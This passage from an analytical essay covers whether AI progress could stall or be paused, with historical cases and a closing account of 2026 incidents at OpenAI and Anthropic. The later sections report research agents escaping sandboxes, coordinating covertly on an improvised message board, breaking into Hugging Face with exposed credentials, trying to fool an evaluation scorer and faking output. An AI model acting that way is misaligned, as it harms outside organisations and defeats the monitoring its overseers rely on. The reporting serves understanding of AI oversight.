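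He thinks reinforcement learning has the same problem, but worse. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimates from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times more RL training improved a model roughly as much as letting it think 100 times longer. An improvement as large as the one between successive GPT generations might need a million times more RL training. Companies got impressive results from RL at first because they were spending so little on it that a tenfold increase barely affected the total training budget. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies that budget by more than five.

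Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to found his own company, objects to the design of language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying correct. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never right.

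LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had been trained on by 2024. He still expects AI to advance, but through systems other than language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposes systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves and use it to plan.

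Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training data but unreliably on others. In one of his early experiments, a network learned to copy even binary numbers, which always end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1, although any child who understood "copy" would have managed it. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He also predicts that rival companies with similar models will fight a price war and struggle to recover their investments.

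Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and each extra disc doubles the number of moves. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely with more. Critics replied that the hardest versions required tens of thousands of moves, more than the models could write out. That is a good reply for the largest puzzles, but some models failed well before they ran out of space.

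### What the capability trends show

Kwa, West and colleagues tested the idea of compounding errors fairly directly in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a study from the research organisation METR. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each system succeeded 50% of the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025 it had reached a little over two hours for GPT-5, and a model writes many thousands of tokens in a task of that length.

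Under LeCun's formula, this should be nearly impossible unless the error rate is tiny. Models probably notice and correct many of their mistakes, contrary to his assumption that they cannot recover. But he is partly right about the shape of the curve. Ord found that METR's results fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. On that model, a system that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes. Users who need reliable work will therefore notice progress later than the headline figures suggest.

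Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but human experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with models that worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems were new, so the result is hard to attribute to memorization. Marcus could still fairly object that competition problems resemble one another more than real-world problems do.

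AI capabilities showed no sign of a plateau by the autumn of 2026 either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had to get past a real company's defences. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Sales are only indirect evidence of ability, since marketing and lower prices also increase them, but customers rarely pay much more for a product that has stopped improving.

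None of this refutes Ord's claim that each improvement costs much more than the last, because budgets were growing enormously when the improvements of 2025 and 2026 came. The real test of his argument would be how much AI improves once budgets stop growing.

### How much progress would survive a freeze in spending

Published growth rates allow a rough answer if we treat progress as growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Three things increase effective compute, and each is easiest to count in doublings per year.

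*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or 1.26 doublings a year. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, or 0.48 doublings a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The eight-month estimate is equivalent to 1.5 doublings a year.

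Together these make 3.2 doublings a year. If spending stays flat, the first contribution disappears and 2.0 remain.

| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | Doublings a year while spending grows | Doublings a year with flat spending | Share of progress that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.6 | 1.3 | 51% |
| 8 months | 3.2 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 5 months | 4.1 | 2.9 | 69% |

On the central estimate, progress that would have taken three years takes about five. Even if developers cut the budget for their largest training run by 90% and held it there, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make up the loss in about 20 months, or about two and a half years with the slowest rate of algorithmic progress.

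These figures are probably too optimistic about progress after a crash. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past improvements saved much more compute in large models than in small ones, so they would have helped less if models had stopped growing. If algorithmic progress fell to half its central rate, about 38% of total progress would remain. Chip designers might also slow down if they lost their customers, though a glut of second-hand chips would make compute cheaper for a while.

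Even that pessimistic case is a slowdown rather than a general pause. Progress would stop only if the best-funded companies abandoned training and their researchers stopped finding improvements, and a crash gives them no reason to do either. It makes efficiency more valuable, because a developer that can get the same result for a tenth of the price has an advantage over rivals that are short of money.

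### How the present compares with the earlier winters

AI no longer depends on a few sponsors, as it did before both winters. About 11,900 organisations each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, and they would not all stop if one government agency or investor lost interest. In a survey for PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), none of 180 technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. The interviews took place between May and July, before share prices fell in the autumn, so some executives may have changed their minds.

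Hardware is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. After a crash in 2027, researchers would have access to millions of powerful chips, probably at a discount.

Two of the old weaknesses remain, concentration and ambitious promises. The money for new data centres still comes from a small group of companies that watch one another closely and could all cut back within a few months. These companies have also bet on similar methods, as the sponsors of expert systems did. If large neural networks trained on text turned out to have a hard limit, every leading developer would reach it at around the same time. The promises are also large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's central business plan as recursive self-improvement. Investors who paid for that could feel as cheated by a merely useful product as DARPA did by Strategic Computing.

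### Signs that a stall had begun

Many investors are watching for a cut in capital spending. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS. The reason for a cut matters more than the announcement. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. That points to a supply bottleneck. A company with weak demand would be more likely to delay its own projects or try to get out of its contracts.

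The price of renting compute at short notice would probably give an earlier warning. Anthropic paid extra for it in the third quarter because chips were scarce. If short-term compute became cheaper than long-term contracts, that would mean suppliers had built more than customers wanted. Anthropic's revenue could also give an early warning. Its growth had slowed since the spring but did not slow further in October, when annualised revenue rose by about 14%, close to the average monthly pace in the third quarter.

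Evidence of a technical plateau would have to come from several developers, since a single training run can fail for ordinary reasons. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each used several times more compute for a new model and got hardly any improvement on tasks that earlier models had failed, and if the length of task that models can complete stayed the same for a year or more. Investors could see this too, and funding might run out soon afterwards.

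## Three earlier technologies that were paused: nuclear power, gene splicing and nuclear tests

People have also stopped developing technologies because they thought them dangerous. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Biologists agreed in 1974 to postpone some gene-splicing experiments, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear weapons tests in 1958. None of these cases closely matches a halt to AI, and Barnett and Scher, who want such a halt, concede that it has no perfect historical analogy. But the cases show that a pause can follow an accident, an agreement among researchers or an agreement among rival states.

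### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account, nobody was injured or exposed to harmful radiation. American utilities ordered no reactors that year or for decades afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the accident ended the industry's growth.

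The yearly figures don't support that. The American columns below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The worldwide construction starts come from *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2022), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which counts construction as starting when builders pour the first major concrete.

| Year | US reactor orders | US orders cancelled | US construction permits | Construction starts worldwide |
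|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 38 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 38 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 43 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 23 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 27 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1987 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
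| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

American orders for nuclear reactors fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998).

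*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined why power plants of all kinds were cancelled or delayed. It listed slower growth in demand first. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed, electricity use grew much more slowly, and many of the plants were no longer needed. Utilities also had trouble borrowing. According to a later GAO report, a nuclear plant could take up to 15 years to complete, and the owner paid interest throughout that time before selling any power. The 1980 report also cited slow regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and shortages of materials and skilled workers.

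The clearest effect of the accident was a brief halt in licensing. The federal regulator issued no operating licences in 1979 and began again in 1980. The effect on cancellations is harder to measure. They rose only from an average of about nine a year in 1975–78 to twelve a year in 1979–82, though Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* described a flood of them after the accident. Interest rates also reached about 20% in 1980 and 1981, so the accident can't account for all of the increase.

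The accident did bring new safety rules, which forced owners to redesign half-built plants. By 1983 utilities had spent about $10 billion on projects they then scrapped, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. In Washington State, the owners of one reactor deferred it indefinitely when it was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1984 that no electric utility would seriously consider a new nuclear plant. It is plausible, though impossible to check, that the accident hurt the industry mostly by preventing a recovery that lower interest rates would otherwise have allowed.

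Utilities stopped ordering reactors, but they kept running the ones they had and finished many that were under construction. The pause therefore didn't show up in electricity output during the 1980s. The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from 11% to 19%.

Chernobyl was a far worse accident. On April 26, 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test, killing about 30 people within months and spreading radioactive material over much of Europe. Worldwide, construction began on about 16 reactors a year from 1981 to 1985, fewer than seven a year from 1987 to 1991, and none in 1995. American decisions can't explain this fall, because the United States had already stopped starting new reactors.

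Even so, worldwide construction starts had nearly halved in 1977 and had declined gradually since. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* lists rising costs and new regulation alongside Chernobyl as causes of the slump. The best evidence for Chernobyl's effect comes from individual countries. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and gave it up in 1990. Japan kept building reactors. It connected ten to its grid between 1991 and 1995, with a median construction time of just under four years, so it must have started most of them after Chernobyl.

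The American pause in construction lasted until 2013. Worldwide, construction starts recovered to 16 in 2010, then dropped to 4 in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. The countries that never stopped building now dominate the industry. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts ten starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia, and finds that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* counts only five places that have abandoned their nuclear programmes altogether: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan.

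Like nuclear power, AI depends on enormous construction projects, borrowed money and a few suppliers. An accident could therefore slow it in the same way, through safety rules that make projects too expensive. But utilities had already stopped ordering reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened, whereas demand for AI was still growing quickly in 2026. The same accident would probably slow a booming industry much less than one in a slump.

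Nuclear utilities also had much weaker reasons to continue than AI companies do. By the end of 1988, 64 utilities owned the country's 110 licensed plants, and most sold power in their own territory without competition. They could cancel a reactor and burn coal instead without losing business to a rival. Building a reactor is also conspicuous and requires a government permit, which a regulator can withhold, whereas a company with an existing data centre can start a training run without anyone outside noticing.

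### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier method, which meant that many more laboratories could do what Berg had planned. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA, to carry a foreign gene into a bacterium, which then copied the gene each time it divided.

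In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, and the rest of genetics continued. The scientists stopped because they thought an accident was possible, although nobody had been hurt.

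In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the halt with safety precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be. They also agreed to use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, which made acceptable many experiments that had seemed reckless a few months earlier. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines.

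The full halt had therefore lasted seven months. The letter began the moratorium, and the conference mostly ended it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of arguments about the risks of AI, describes the moratorium as universally observed and wrongly credits the conference with calling for it. Historians know of no serious breach during those months, but nobody inspected any laboratories.

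*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own research. Gene-splicing researchers could do so because their field was tiny. The method was barely a year old, and most of the people able to use it knew one another. Nearly all of them depended on NIH or similar public funders abroad, so anyone who ignored the request risked their grants as well as their reputation. Cohen controlled the most useful plasmid and asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to do the most worrying experiments. Waiting was also a small sacrifice, because everyone lost the same few months and the letter had already proposed an international meeting to decide what came next.

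Even a small field can fail to pause its research. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade a similarly small group to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, partly because they wanted credit for the discovery and doubted that others would hold back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several studies that use those years, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had one, as a model for AI today. Szilard's failure seems the closer parallel for AI companies, since each expects the others to continue.

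The biologists soon also stood to make money from their research, which made restraint harder. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company built on the new method, in April 1976. The following year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while racing to clone the insulin gene. The team later said it had destroyed the results. The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none.

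Governments were even less likely to feel bound by what scientists had agreed. While American and European biologists were debating laboratory safety, the Soviet government was building Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that used genetic engineering to develop weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work, in 1972.

The biologists restarted quickly because they only had to solve a practical problem, how to stop bacteria from escaping, and it had a practical solution. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. As laboratories cloned more genes and nothing went wrong, NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s onwards.

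AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, so a pause that waited for one would have no obvious end date. There are fewer leading AI developers than there were laboratories splicing genes in 1974, but no common funder can discipline them, they compete for customers and investors, and a few months' delay could cost one of them billions. A frontier training run is easier to spot than a gene-splicing experiment, because it fills a data centre rather than a laboratory bench.

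### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

The campaign against nuclear tests grew out of an accident. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. By early 1958 thousands of scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling to end testing.

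The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series of them, and resumed in the autumn because the Americans and British had continued. By then President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. All sides rushed to test before the deadline. After two more Soviet tests in the first days of November, none of the three governments tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

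The countries observing the moratorium had not signed an agreement or settled what counted as a test. During the moratorium, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos carried out about 35 secret experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The laboratory did not consider these to be weapons tests. An agreement to stop large AI training runs would also have to define which runs count as large, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below that threshold.

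The moratorium weakened well before it ended. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris failed. In August 1961, with Soviet and American forces confronting each other over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would test again, and it did so on September 1. Over the next two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT.

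A test series as large as the Soviet one of 1961 takes months to prepare, and American intelligence had given no clear warning of it. The moratorium banned explosions but not preparations for them. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but was not ready to start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. A pause may only delay the work if every party stays ready to resume at full speed, and an AI pause could have the same result if companies spent it buying chips.

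The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the American and Soviet governments close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. The two sides had been arguing for years about how to detect cheating. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, and American planes detected the first Soviet bomb test this way in 1949. Instruments can also pick up the pressure wave from an explosion in the atmosphere, and the sound of an underwater explosion travels across whole oceans.

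An underground test is hard to detect except by the tremor it causes. In 1958 experts from both sides estimated that about 180 monitoring stations, backed by inspections, could identify explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. New American data soon suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a bomb set off in a huge underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 it was offering three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

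The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow in August 1963, avoided the problem by allowing underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect these explosions from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

Under the treaty, the three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined. But weapons development continued through underground tests, which account for roughly three quarters of the 2,000 or so nuclear tests ever conducted. The treaty had removed the part of testing that frightened the public, and governments took another 33 years to adopt a treaty against all tests, which has still not entered into force. An AI agreement that restricted only public releases could similarly ease public concern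 while development continued.

France and China refused to sign. Both were still developing weapons that the three signatories already had, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a proposal on AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might therefore object to a pause that began while American companies were ahead.

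The most encouraging similarity between nuclear testing and AI is the small number of parties needed for a pause. Three governments could stop nearly all nuclear testing in 1958, and the governments of the United States and China could stop most frontier AI development today. The comparison is weakest on commercial value. Nobody sold nuclear explosions, so no company lost customers and no investor lost a fortune under a test ban. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but its computations, like underground tests, are hard to identify from a distance. Outsiders can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so most proposals for an AI treaty rely on some form of inspection or monitoring inside the data centres.

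### What people did instead

All these pauses were easier because the people who stopped had an alternative that served much the same purpose. Utilities burned coal and, later, gas. Biologists worked on less dangerous genes and then used weakened bacteria. Weapons designers moved their tests underground. Banning underground tests too would have left the designers with no way to try out new bombs, and in 1963 the Americans and Soviets could not agree to do it.

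During a pause, AI companies could sell their existing models and build narrow systems for tasks such as drug discovery. That would satisfy many customers but probably not investors, and the revenue might not cover the companies' compute contracts.

A substitute for a paused activity can also advance the dangerous technology. Burning coal instead of using nuclear power did not make a reactor accident more likely, but the underground tests that replaced atmospheric ones produced better warheads. During a ban on large training runs, work on more efficient algorithms could similarly make AI more capable.

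## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately paused parts of their work after AI agents entered computer systems without permission. The worst case was a break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice between July and October, and in September it shelved a model it had planned to release.

### Warnings before the break-in

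The agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions for two months before they reached Hugging Face. In May the company was training several research models with RL in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. On May 12 an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it in an internal service that supplied software packages to many sandboxes. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, partly with the help of these notes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

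OpenAI had chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents taking a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading the response had not grasped that agents were working together.

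### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on customers' models, to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

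On July 8 an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board, and more than 50 other agents joined within hours. Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune reported in August that four other services were also victims. OpenAI's technical report gives a narrower account, in which the agents logged in to other services with exposed credentials but exploited flaws in only one besides Hugging Face.

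Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were attacking another firm. It noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

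Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has the best figures on the attack's scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to the Redwood researcher's short summary of the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

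### Why the agents did it

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver.

METR found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer, and according to METR they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

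These explanations overlap, since METR also found agents that joined the attack to get answers to their own tasks. METR's account is probably the better one for the group as a whole, because it draws on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover, and the investigators had so much text that they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of it. Agents had also faked some of the output in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes that METR saw were small and easy to spot.

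Many agents noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. Some refused to take part. One hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced the habit. A model like that will look for another security flaw after one is fixed, so a pause that only improves security leaves the cause in place. OpenAI also changed its training, for example by rewarding models that stop and report a broken task.

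OpenAI argues that its monitoring system, as expanded by late August in response to the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had seen an alert in June and let the test continue, so whether another alert would have stopped the attack depends on how they would have interpreted it.

### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had already shut off internal access to one model before it knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. The model could work on a problem for hours or days, and it kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and asked the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's tests had not caught this behavior, so it suspended access and wrote new ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its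 sandbox, so it pulled the plug* identifies the model as the one that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry about two months earlier. OpenAI published its post on July 20, the day it connected its agents to the much larger Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by early September.

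Some of these break-ins were probably more ordinary accidents. On July 29 Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, told OpenAI that in one case its testers had mistakenly left their environment connected to the internet. The imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. A person could have made the same error, which is better evidence of careless testing than of a problem with the model. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had enough information to identify their target as an outside company.

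In September it became public that OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. They found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions involving them.

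### The pauses of July and August

To contain the damage, OpenAI first locked away the research model's weights and suspended much of the tool-using work in its research clusters. The two-week pause that followed covered RL on its latest models intended for release, but not smaller training runs or product work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the delay besides the break-in. There was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's safety rules call that level of ability "Critical" and require stronger protections during development as well as at release. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the break-in, although OpenAI would then have found it easier to believe its existing protections were good enough.

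To restart, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and extended its monitoring to all tool-using RL and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring software examines what a model does as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can call in staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. This extra compute use continues after the pause, and a company under pressure to save compute would be tempted to reduce it.

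OpenAI held its largest planned RL run longer, restarting it on August 28 once the new requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI discovered the break-in, it lasted 39 days. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not stop OpenAI from preparing the current version for customers. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after the restart. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to AI with broadly human-level abilities.

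Anthropic described its own halts in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and, for several weeks, paused the RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) that it considered riskier. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only some types of training task. Anthropic said a separate six-week delay in its pretraining was not a response to any incident.

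### The escape in September and the 11-day stop

News reports disagree about the date of the next incident at OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, from a syndicated feed, gives September 2, while OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives September 20. The later date is right, because OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and said the pause had begun 11 days earlier. The syndicated version is probably missing the zero in "20".

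The agent was in training, and its task was to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to have a live connection. When the searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions through the gap to a public chatbot. After getting a correct answer about the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach the wider web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

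This did far less harm than the July break-in, and the monitoring raised an alert. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had told its staff to halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. The rule may not have covered this alert, but the delay suggests that the new procedures were not yet working well.

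OpenAI abandoned the model for good, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the model's actions. It also decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses.

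The wording doesn't make clear whether all of OpenAI's advanced training had stopped, though many reports took it to mean that. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, and when OpenAI announced that it had resumed, it mentioned only RL and internal inference. Pretraining doesn't require a model to use tools, so it may well have continued.

The wider pause may also have been shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI stopped the affected run on September 20 and decided to pause the rest afterwards. It had announced that decision by September 25, according to the Associated Press, so the wider pause lasted at least six days and at most 11.

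### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

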